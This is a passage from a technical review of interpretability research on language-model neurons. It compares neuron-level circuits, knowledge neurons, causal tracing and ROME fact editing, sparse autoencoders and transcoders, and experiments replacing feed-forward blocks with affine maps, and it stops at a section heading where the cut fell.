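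Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ranked neurons with a method called RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant, by fixing the attention weights, the divisors in RMSNorm and the σ(z) in SiLU at their values for the current prompt. Gated neurons need a correction because they multiply two readings. If the readings are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each reading by its slope and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product. These approximations are used only for the ranking, and the ablations that follow use the unmodified model.

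### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is a small part of a model, such as a set of neurons, that is supposed to account for some behavior. To test one, researchers choose a score m for the behavior and measure it in four conditions: with the whole model intact, with everything outside the circuit ablated, with only the circuit ablated, and with everything ablated. Then

faithfulness = [m(circuit kept) − m(all ablated)] / [m(intact) − m(all ablated)]

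completeness = [m(circuit ablated) − m(all ablated)] / [m(intact) − m(all ablated)]

Suppose the score is 5 for the intact model and 1 with everything ablated. If keeping only the circuit gives 4.6, faithfulness is 0.9. If ablating only the circuit gives 1.4, completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. A circuit can be faithful without being complete if the rest of the model contains a backup.

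### Two hundred neurons for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues looked for circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four kinds of sentence openings:

| Opening | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | is |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | has |
| The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | do |

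Each opening was paired with one of the opposite grammatical number, such as "The parent". The metric was the right verb's logit (its value before softmax) minus the wrong verb's. For each task, Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons on 300 training pairs, kept the top ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs with mean ablation. They counted a neuron separately at each token position.

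With integrated gradients, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of coordinates of the blocks' outputs. Earlier comparisons used the output coordinates, where the down-projection has already mixed the neurons together, so they greatly understated how useful neurons are. The model has 458,752 neurons at each token position, but with RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly matching circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. Neuron activations also gave much smaller circuits than block outputs in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

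Arora and colleagues examined a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". The important neurons at the subject and the word after it were mostly in the middle layers and tracked the noun's number. Those at the last word before the verb were mostly in the final layers and tracked the verb's form. One neuron from the first group, in layer 17, responds to plural nouns in several languages. Its automatic description mentions "words indicating qualities or categories" but not plurals, and the plural pattern was clear only from the examples.

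The figure of 200 neurons is for a narrow task. Neurons that promote verbs in general make both verb forms more likely, and the score cancels whatever they add equally to the two. The test sentences also came from the same templates as the training sentences. Few neurons are needed, but a circuit drawn from the top 1,000 needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness.

### From Dallas to Austin

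The next task is to answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model can first find the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. Arora and colleagues traced the circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the top five answers. They picked out 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups. In the table, 23.8079 means neuron 8079 in layer 23, and the sign shows whether the neuron's positive or negative activations belong to the group.

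| Group | Neurons | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 3.14335−, 4.13489−, 13.4038+, 16.13326−, 19.2520−, 20.3520+ | 3.14335 is specific to English, 4.13489 is multilingual, and 19.2520 responds to Washington, D.C. |
| State | 0.9296−, 2.5246+, 4.604−, 19.4478+, 21.5790−, 21.12118− | 0.9296 is specific to English, 2.5246 is multilingual, and 19.4478 responds to statehood |
| Dallas | 0.12136−, 5.8659+ | 0.12136 responds mainly to Houston, 5.8659 to various places in Texas |
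| Texas | 6.10965−, 21.3093+ | |
| Say a capital | 17.3663+, 21.4924−, 23.2709−, 23.8079− | The descriptions of all four mention capitals |
| Say Austin | 30.8371+, 31.4876+, 31.6705+ | 30.8371 responds to words ending in "un" |

The layers roughly follow the order of the reasoning. The "Dallas" neurons are in layers 0 and 5, most of those for saying a capital are in layers 21 to 23, and those for saying "Austin" are in the last two layers. The "Dallas" neurons respond to Houston and to Texas places in general, and no neuron in the table is specific to Dallas. A description of either neuron alone would therefore not show its role here.

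Arora and colleagues then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "State" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, which is good evidence that the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step. If it had memorized "Austin" as the answer for Dallas, we would not expect suppressing Texas neurons to produce another state's capital. However, the researchers chose the multipliers separately for each group and assigned no role to the other 234 neurons in the circuit.

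They also tested neuron 23.8079 by itself on 50 such questions. This neuron is described as responding to the word "is" when it refers to state capitals. On most questions, changing this one activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) argued in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that particular neurons store particular facts. They gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and used integrated gradients to score each neuron's contribution to the probability of the right answer. For each fact, they used several differently worded prompts and kept the neurons that scored high on most of them, which they called knowledge neurons.

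"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, but we can learn little about BERT from this number because the researchers adjusted the cutoff for each relation until the average fell between 2 and 5. Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen just for their high activations lowered the probability by 1.5%.

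The drop in probability that Dai and colleagues found after zeroing the neurons is partly built into their method, which selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. Adding up a neuron's slopes from 0 to its actual activation gives, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, exactly the drop from zeroing that neuron alone. Their test on new text is more informative. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on web sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer (with the answer masked), compared with 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the subject.

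Zeroing the knowledge neurons still left the correct answer with 71% of its original probability, so most of what BERT used to answer was outside those neurons. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none. Some of these neurons may therefore respond to a relation, such as "capital of", rather than to a single fact.

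### Causal tracing and editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in whole blocks instead of single neurons. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. In the second, random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" makes the model less likely to answer "Seattle". The third repeats the noisy run but restores one internal vector to its value from the normal run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored vector carries information that matters for the answer.

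Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward blocks recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing on Gemma-2-2B and used the results to choose layers 3 to 10 for editing.

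To test the conclusion, Meng and colleagues tried to change facts by editing one down-projection matrix, a method they called ROME. Suppose the goal is to move the Space Needle to Paris. The "key" k* is the block's whole list of activations at the subject's last token, averaged over several contexts. Gradient descent then finds an output vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris". The edit changes the matrix W so that k* produces v*, while changing the output for other activations as little as possible. For any other list of activations k, the output changes by

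(v* − Wk*) · (k·C⁻¹k*) / (k*·C⁻¹k*)

where C records which activations tend to occur together in Wikipedia text. If C is the identity matrix, a k perpendicular to k* is unaffected, and a k of the same length at 60° to k* gets half the change.

This "key" is different from the key in the key-value memory account, which is one neuron's input weights. ROME changes the output weights of every neuron that is active for the subject, so a successful edit doesn't show that any one neuron holds the fact. On a standard test, 99.8% of ROME's edits produced the new answer, compared with 99.6% for ordinary fine-tuning of one layer.

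### Finding a fact and changing it are different problems

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit is weak evidence about where a fact was stored. Such an edit doesn't show that edits work better where tracing gives a stronger signal, that editing there is necessary, or that no other place would work as well. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the best layer for editing was already found in 2023 to be largely unrelated to the layer that tracing identifies. This can happen because any block that writes to the stream at "Needle" can add a vector that later attention will copy, whether or not that block originally supplied "Seattle".

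Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* traced "Paris" to layers 16, 12 and 20 for three different sentences about the Eiffel Tower. But localization can be useful for editing in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Across layers, the correlation between tracing strength and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits in Dream also worked well in many layers where the tracing signal was weak.

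### GPT-2's last block

Balogh reran Dai and colleagues' method on the last block of GPT-2 Small and interpreted the results differently. He had already identified 27 of the block's 3,072 neurons as what he calls a routing program. Seven of them are active on most ordinary text. Of the other 20, five nearly always fire together and push the output toward words like "the" and "in", ten mostly suppress wrong candidates, and five respond to boundaries such as paragraph breaks.

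On 20 factual prompts, an average of 7.3 of the top 20 "knowledge neurons" belonged to this group of 27, and many of the same neurons appeared for nearly every fact. A neuron that stored one fact shouldn't keep appearing for unrelated ones. Zeroing the top 20 raised the right answer's probability on 17 of the 20 prompts, and by 8 percentage points on average across all 20. According to Balogh, these neurons push the output toward common words, so removing them lets through an answer that is already in the residual stream.

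The increase is puzzling because Dai and colleagues' scores should be higher for neurons whose removal lowers the probability. Either zeroing 20 neurons together has a very different effect from zeroing each alone, or the ranking included neurons with large negative scores.

The ablations also show that the size of a neuron's output can be a poor guide to its effect on perplexity. When the routing neurons are most active, the five that fire together supply 54% of the size of the block's output, but zeroing them raised perplexity by only 0.2%. The ten that suppress candidates supply 23%, and zeroing them raised it by 1.3%.

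Balogh suggests that ROME, too, changes routing rather than stored facts, but his experiments don't test this. ROME edits middle blocks at the subject's last token, and by the last block the answer may already have reached the end of the prompt. The study covers one block of one small model, and Balogh found no similar group of neurons in the model's other 11 blocks.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found much more specialized neurons in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, they looked for the neuron with the strongest and steadiest activation across prompts about it. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 cut a normalized measure of recall about Obama from 1 to 0.12, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. By their criteria, 131 of the 200 neurons had such selective effects.

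They also replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X an average entity vector, and activated one entity's neuron. On questions the model could normally answer, the right answer was among the top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. Such a neuron seems to identify who or what the text is about, and later blocks can supply the facts.

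This is the best evidence so far for something like a lookup by a single neuron, but it has clear limits. Multiplying by −3 removes the neuron's contribution and also writes a strong signal in the opposite direction. Yona and colleagues chose the activation strength separately for each entity, from values up to 200. The effects were weaker and less consistent in other model families. Some neurons may also respond to a name more than to an entity, since Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy.

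### Arithmetic in digits, words and code

Besides facts, arithmetic can be used to test whether a neuron has a stable role, because the same sum can appear as digits, a word problem or Python code. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama-3 models. They built on work by Nikankin and colleagues, who described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics" in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result in a certain range or with a certain remainder.

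For each format, they ranked the neurons in the upper half of Llama-3-8B by how much swapping in their activations from another problem changed the answer. The three rankings overlapped most when cut off at the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. They mean-ablated every neuron in those layers except the shared ones, and the model kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction once the circuits had about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Ablating only the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

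They then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. The transfer is weaker evidence for this than the percentages make it appear. They copied activations from layer 16 upward, and a linear probe could already read the answer from the stream at layer 19, so the copied activations may have carried the finished answer across. That would show that the model writes the answer into the stream the same way for each format, but not that it uses the same computation to reach it.

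The neurons' roles were also only partly stable across formats. Each neuron can have several pattern labels, and on average only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats. The overlap between labels in two formats averaged 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Broad damage

Removing many neurons can damage a model in general, so a drop on one task means little without a control. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ablated 4,157 neurons associated with storytelling in Llama-3.1-8B and, for comparison, random sets of the same size. Ablating the storytelling neurons hurt prediction more on texts that were more like stories (a correlation of 0.65), while ablating the random sets produced no such trend. However, ablating the story-related components also made generated text worse in general.

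Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, report a more extreme case. Their "neurons" are rows and columns of weight matrices, mostly in attention. Zeroing the ones that text and image models share lowered three models' scores on a mathematics benchmark to 0. Zeroing random sets of the same size lowered the scores less, but a score of 0 could mean that the models no longer produced usable answers to any question.

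### Every ablation is a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show why the same ablation can be mild for one neuron and extreme for another. They asked models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. The midpoint between a neuron's activations on the two statements is the neutral value, because it favors neither answer. The table shows how far zeroing would push three made-up neurons from their activation on the true statement.

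| Activation, true statement | Activation, false statement | What zeroing does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Sets the neuron to the neutral value |
| 4 | 0 | Gives the neuron its value for the false statement |
| 5 | 4 | Pushes it nine times as far past neutral as the false statement does |

The first case is the only one in which zeroing simply removes the neuron's information about the answer. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average, but it can still be extreme for a pair whose activations are nearly the same.

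In four gated models from different families, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that seem to have a large effect on the verdict. Setting these neurons to the values they take on the opposite statement reduced the models' preference for the right answer by 53% to 57%. Doing the same to every neuron and attention head would reverse the preference, a drop of 200%, so the one or two neurons account for a little over a quarter of the full effect.

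The same experiments help to explain why later components often seem to compensate when researchers remove an important one. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later neurons and attention directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth. For 68 of them, the contribution to the verdict changed roughly linearly with the signal from the main neurons. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which opposed the right answer less when the main signal was weaker.

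Suppose a main neuron adds 4 to the right answer's lead and a counterweight responds by subtracting 1. Ablating the main neuron also removes the counterweight's response, so the lead falls by only 3. The counterweight is following the same rule as before, even though the smaller drop looks like a repair. In Gemma-2-9B, one counterweight lowered the lead by 2.1 in the untouched model and raised it by as much as 3.9 when Ahmad and colleagues reversed the main signal strongly enough. Someone who ablated that neuron only in the untouched model would conclude that it works against the right answer. The straight-line rule comes from one true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether it holds when a model writes longer text.

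## Neurons compared with learned feature dictionaries

Polysemantic neurons are hard to describe, even when ablation shows that they matter. Since 2023, many researchers have therefore studied learned features instead. A second network, usually a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, learns these features from the model's activations. The full set of features is called a dictionary.

A learned feature dictionary has the same shape as a feed-forward block, and each feature has its own input weights, threshold and output weights. But a dictionary is usually much wider than the block, and its training keeps most features at zero, so often fewer than a hundred are active at a time. The question is whether these features are better units than the model's own neurons.

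### How a sparse autoencoder learns

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input. For a vector h of the model's activations, feature i has the activation

fᵢ = ReLU((h − b)·eᵢ + cᵢ)

and the autoencoder rebuilds h as

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here eᵢ is the feature's reader, dᵢ is its writer (a vector of length 1), and b and cᵢ are learned biases. Training minimizes

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

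The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalizes activity. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1. Two features that each copy one neuron can rebuild this pair with a penalty of 2λ, but a single feature with the writer (0.71, 0.71) can rebuild it with a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favors features that match patterns of neurons that are often active together. Many newer dictionaries have no penalty and keep only the k largest activations at each token.

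### Anthropic's one-layer model

Because of superposition, a block may represent more features than it has neurons, so researchers made dictionaries wider than the layer they describe. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion vectors of neuron activations.

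An early attempt to prevent superposition trained models with very sparse activations, but their neurons still responded to unrelated things. This happens because a polysemantic neuron can give better predictions even without superposition. Suppose one on-off neuron has to help predict the next token, and the text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, each followed by its own token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is only 0.69.

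One of the learned features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share rises to 98% when the feature's activation is above 5. The neuron whose activations correlate best with this feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone examining neurons one at a time would probably miss the feature. Ablating the feature made Arabic text harder for the model to predict. An autoencoder trained on a second transformer, with a different random initialization, found a very similar feature.

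An annotator scored the interpretability of features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from their whole activation range. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and Bricken and colleagues considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. But the features didn't capture everything the block does. Replacing the neurons' activations with the output of a 4,096-feature autoencoder preserved 79% of the block's contribution to prediction, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%.

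### Tracing a feature back through the block

A learned feature that reads a block's output may depend on thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. To find out what in the block's input raises the feature, researchers replace the block with a linear approximation at one particular input. For an ungated block, this gives the direction

v = (w₁·e)s₁r₁ + (w₂·e)s₂r₂ + …

where e is the feature's reader, and rᵢ, wᵢ and sᵢ are neuron i's reader, its writer and the slope of GELU at its pre-activation.

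The three-neuron block from the first section can serve as an example. Suppose a learned feature has the reader (0, 1), so it reads the second coordinate of the block's output. At the input (1.4, 0.2), the neurons' slopes are 1.085, −0.083 and 1.083, and their writers have dot products of 0, 2 and 1 with the feature's reader. Neuron 1 drops out, and the sum is

v = 2 × (−0.083) × (−1, 2) + 1.083 × (2, 1) ≈ (2.33, 0.75)

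Raising the first input coordinate by 0.1 should therefore raise the feature's reading by about 0.23. The exact change is 0.24.

In a real model, the next step is to compare v with every token's embedding. In a one-layer GELU model, the examples that activated one learned feature most strongly showed it responding to an opening parenthesis followed by a quotation mark, as in computer code. The traced direction matched that token best, but it also matched the Hindi character ह. In a test prompt, the feature did respond to ह, though less strongly. Nothing in its top examples had suggested this response.

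The weakness of this method is that v changes with the input, so a direction traced on one text may not apply to another. At (−1.4, −0.2), for example, the same feature in the three-neuron block has v ≈ (−2.17, 4.33), which points partly the opposite way.

### Transcoders

A transcoder avoids this problem by reading the block's input and learning to predict the block's output. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The loss is the same as for the autoencoder above, except that the first term compares the transcoder's output with the block's output.

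Because each feature reads the stream directly, its connections to earlier features don't change with the input. Leaving out normalization, an earlier feature adds

(earlier feature's activation) × (its writer · the later feature's reader)

to the later feature's pre-activation. Only the first factor depends on the text. Researchers can calculate the second from the weights and see which features could ever raise the later one. The same method works for tokens. For one feature in GPT-2 Small's first layer, the best-matching tokens included "owsky", "kowski", "zyk" and "chenko", so it probably responds to Polish and similar surnames.

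This is convenient, but it describes the transcoder. The model's own block might compute the same output differently. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found clear patterns in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features. The test didn't include the block's own neurons.

### Neurons on the dictionary benchmark

In 2025, Ye and colleagues scored neurons from five models (GPT-2, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) on SAEBench, a set of tests designed for feature dictionaries. They treated each neuron's activation as a feature activation and its output weights as the feature's output vector. They also tested a version that keeps only the ten strongest neurons at each token, and a randomly initialized model. The table shows results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B.

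| Test | Autoencoder | Transcoder | Neurons | Ten strongest neurons | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Automatic description | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Removing a misleading cue | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

Sparse probing selects the few features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without some property, and trains a classifier on them. The autoencoder scored 0.019 higher than the neurons, which scored 0.029 higher than the random model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the autoencoder scored 0.879, the neurons 0.876 and the random model 0.837.

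Absorption measures how far a simple concept has been split among several features. For example, a feature for words starting with S might not respond to some of those words because more specific features respond to them instead. Neurons had lower absorption scores than dictionaries, which is better, but so did the random model, so a low score is not evidence of meaningful features.

For the automatic description score, a language model describes a feature and then predicts which of 14 texts activate it. Dictionaries scored higher than the full set of neurons, but most of the gap disappeared when only the ten strongest neurons at each token were counted. The scores are hard to interpret because exactly two of the 14 texts activate the feature, so answering "inactive" every time would give an accuracy of 0.857, higher than any average in the table.

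The last row comes from a test in which a classifier has learned to rely on a misleading cue, such as gender when it should identify professions. The test removes the 20 features most associated with the cue and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns. The dictionaries' advantage is clearest here, but Ye and colleagues give this result little weight because the scores change a lot with the number of features removed.

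Human judgments of neurons and autoencoder features were also close. An annotator found no clear pattern in 36 of 50 neurons and 35 of 50 autoencoder features. Transcoders did better, with no clear pattern in 23 features, but mainly because more of their features responded to surface patterns such as a particular word. Eight neurons, nine autoencoder features and 11 transcoder features responded to a broader concept.

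These results differ sharply from Anthropic's, and the choice of examples may be part of the reason. The annotator in the 2025 study saw only each feature's ten strongest texts, while Anthropic's annotator saw examples from the whole activation range, which makes polysemantic neurons easier to recognize. Anthropic's model also differed in having only one layer and no gates.

### Added detail or invention?

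Despite the similar scores, most transcoder features had no close match among the neurons. For each feature, Ye and colleagues found the neuron in the same layer with the most similar writer. The cosine similarity between the two writers was below 0.3 for 66% of the features and above 0.9 for only 3.2%. Many of the unmatched features were still meaningful, and 28% of those the researchers examined responded to a concept.

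The transcoder may have separated patterns that the neurons mix, as dictionaries are meant to, or it may have produced features that the block doesn't use. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their analysis which happened, but conclude that dictionaries offer only a limited advantage over neurons.

The benchmark may also be too insensitive to show a larger advantage. If a random model scores 0.798 on sparse probing and the best method scores 0.854, the test mostly measures information available without training. Two other studies support this objection.

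Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The automatic description scores were often similar, but features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Bricken and colleagues had also noticed single-token features when they shuffled their model's weights. A high description score therefore shows that a feature is easy to describe, as a feature for the word "file" would be even in a random model.

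In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, the decoder vectors had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. This autoencoder scored 0.87 for automatic description, compared with 0.90 for a normal one, and did about as well at editing facts. These results are less surprising given that a vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a learned component of length 0.6. When the decoder vectors were fixed, the autoencoder matched normal training on some probing tests but was clearly worse at editing and at reconstructing the activations. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on autoencoders, and they didn't test transcoders.

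Evidence from a much larger model also favors dictionaries. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, compared 100 random autoencoder features from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons. The features had significantly higher automatic description scores and responded to more specific things. However, the autoencoder read the residual stream, which contains the output of every earlier block, while the neurons came from a single block.

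### Many transcoder features are neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many features that closely match single neurons.

A gated neuron has two readers, so Shabalin and Piotrowski first had to decide what counts as its reader. When the gate is open, the neuron approximately multiplies the gate reading x·g by the plain reading x·r. The gradient of this product is (x·r)g + (x·g)r. If the two readings are about equal, the neuron is most sensitive to the direction g + r. If the plain reading is negative but about the same size, the neuron is most sensitive to r − g. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative ones. A transcoder feature counts as a "neuron feature" if its reader and writer both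 have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 8.9% of the dictionary but 63.8% of all feature activations. In the 27-billion-parameter version, they made up 37.1% of the dictionary and 82.8% of activations. Their share of activations was 38% to 65% in the other model families, and much lower in early layers.

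This conflicts less with the 3.2% from 2025 than it first appears to, because that figure counted features rather than activations and used a stricter cutoff in a middle layer. It also did not count output vectors that point in opposite directions as matches, so a transcoder feature that reproduces a gated neuron's negative activations would have counted as unmatched.

The remaining features seem less closely connected to the block. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder's output and the block's output respond to small changes in the input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the two response matrices had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone gave the same value, while the remaining features alone gave only 0.05. The remaining features help the transcoder predict the block's output, but they don't capture how the block responds to small changes in its input.

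Learned features also depend more on chance than neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random start, each with about a million features. Only about 22,000 features appeared in both, and nearly half of these were neuron features. When the transcoders had 32,000 features each, 9,800 appeared in both, and more than three quarters of these were neuron features.

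The starting point can determine whether a transcoder's features resemble neurons. With a random start, 11% of readers ended up with a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some neuron. When each reader started near a neuron's direction, 92% did, and the transcoder reached the same loss sooner. Very different dictionaries can therefore fit the block about equally well, so a good fit isn't evidence that a particular dictionary contains the features the model uses.

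### What dictionaries find and neurons miss

Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the probing comparison on 113 tasks, using a single feature per task. Neurons scored higher than transcoders in all eight models, by 0.011 to 0.071. The tasks where dictionaries did better mostly involved detecting particular pairs of words, so the researchers built another test from 1,500 common phrases such as "social security".

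In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder feature that the test selected had the phrase in its strongest example for 75.6% of these phrases, compared with 0% for neurons. A classifier using several neurons could still detect the phrases almost perfectly, so a probe can succeed even when no individual unit responds specifically to the concept. This is another reason to doubt that probing scores can settle this comparison. The result may also depend on architecture, because neurons in Gemma 4 26B, which divides its blocks into experts, passed the stricter test for 20.1% of phrases.

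In another test, a language model received ten excerpts for each of two units and had to pick which unit a new excerpt belonged to. It was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder features when the excerpts came from the units' strongest activations, but less accurate for neurons when they came from the whole range. This supports the explanation above for why the 2023 and 2025 studies had different findings.

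Transcoders can also separate meanings that neurons combine. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active, and none is specific to red. The transcoder has features specific to red, each a mixture of two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this as preliminary evidence that some neurons combine meanings and that dictionaries can sometimes separate them.

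Neurons are at least a serious alternative to learned features for tracing a model's behavior. In the subject-verb agreement experiments, circuits made of neurons were about as small as those made of autoencoder features, and Arora and colleagues argue that new dictionary methods should always be compared with neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a model restricted to its strongest neurons, with a trained linear correction, stayed closer to the original model's predictions than one using transcoders. However, the correction was trained directly to keep predictions close, while transcoders are usually trained only to match the block's output, so the comparison may have favored the neurons.

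### A model whose units are known

A fairer test of dictionaries needs a model whose features researchers already know. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons per block, of which only the eight strongest can be active at each token. Its neurons are much easier to describe than those of an ordinary model with the same prediction loss (a score of 0.866 compared with 0.605), so it is reasonable to treat them as the known features when testing a dictionary.

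They then trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on one block, giving each the correct number of total and active features. On average, a neuron's true writer had a cosine of 0.709 with the closest transcoder writer and 0.465 with the closest autoencoder writer. This favors transcoders, but the typical match was far from exact even under these unusually good conditions. The transcoder imitated the block with a prediction error of only 1% without recovering the block's own writers.

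Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary dense block to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse block's neurons. In this case, the dense neurons would be the wrong units for explaining what the block had learned, and something like a dictionary would be needed to separate the mixed signals.

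## Architecture experiments: removing or replacing the nonlinearity

Describing a block as a bank of detectors, whether neurons or dictionary features, assumes that its nonlinearity matters. Researchers can test this by removing the nonlinearity or by training models with a different one. Without a nonlinearity, a block is a single affine map. If a model predicts almost as well when an affine map replaces a trained block, most of what that block did was close to linear.

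### One block at a time

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) tested replacing feed-forward blocks with affine maps in six ungated models. For each block, he collected inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and used regularized least squares to find the affine map that best predicts the outputs. He then replaced the block with this map, left the rest of the model unchanged, and measured the change in perplexity.

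Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token in nats. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. A 1% increase in perplexity means the average loss has risen by about 0.01 nats.

| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer to replace | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | Layer 8: +1.6% | Layer 23: +12.3% |
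| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | Layer 5: +0.38% | Layer 31: +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | Layer 5: +8.6% | Layer 2: +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | Layer 12: +3.1% | Layer 6: +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | Layer 6: +7.4% | Layer 2: +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | Layer 10: +1.9% | Layer 0: +513.2% |

In GPT-2 Large, replacing any single block doesn't raise perplexity much. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the first block makes perplexity six times higher. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers whose replacement raises perplexity by less than 4%, but his table shows no such layers for Pythia-160M or Pythia-1B. He tested only five or six layers in those models, so some of the untested layers may fall below 4%.

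Balogh suspects that Pythia's feed-forward blocks are harder to replace than GPT-2's because they read the same input as the attention blocks, in parallel. In GPT-2, the feed-forward block reads the residual stream after attention has added to it, which may leave less nonlinear computation to do. He didn't test this explanation, and the two families also differ in other ways, such as how they represent position.

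### What a small average cost can hide

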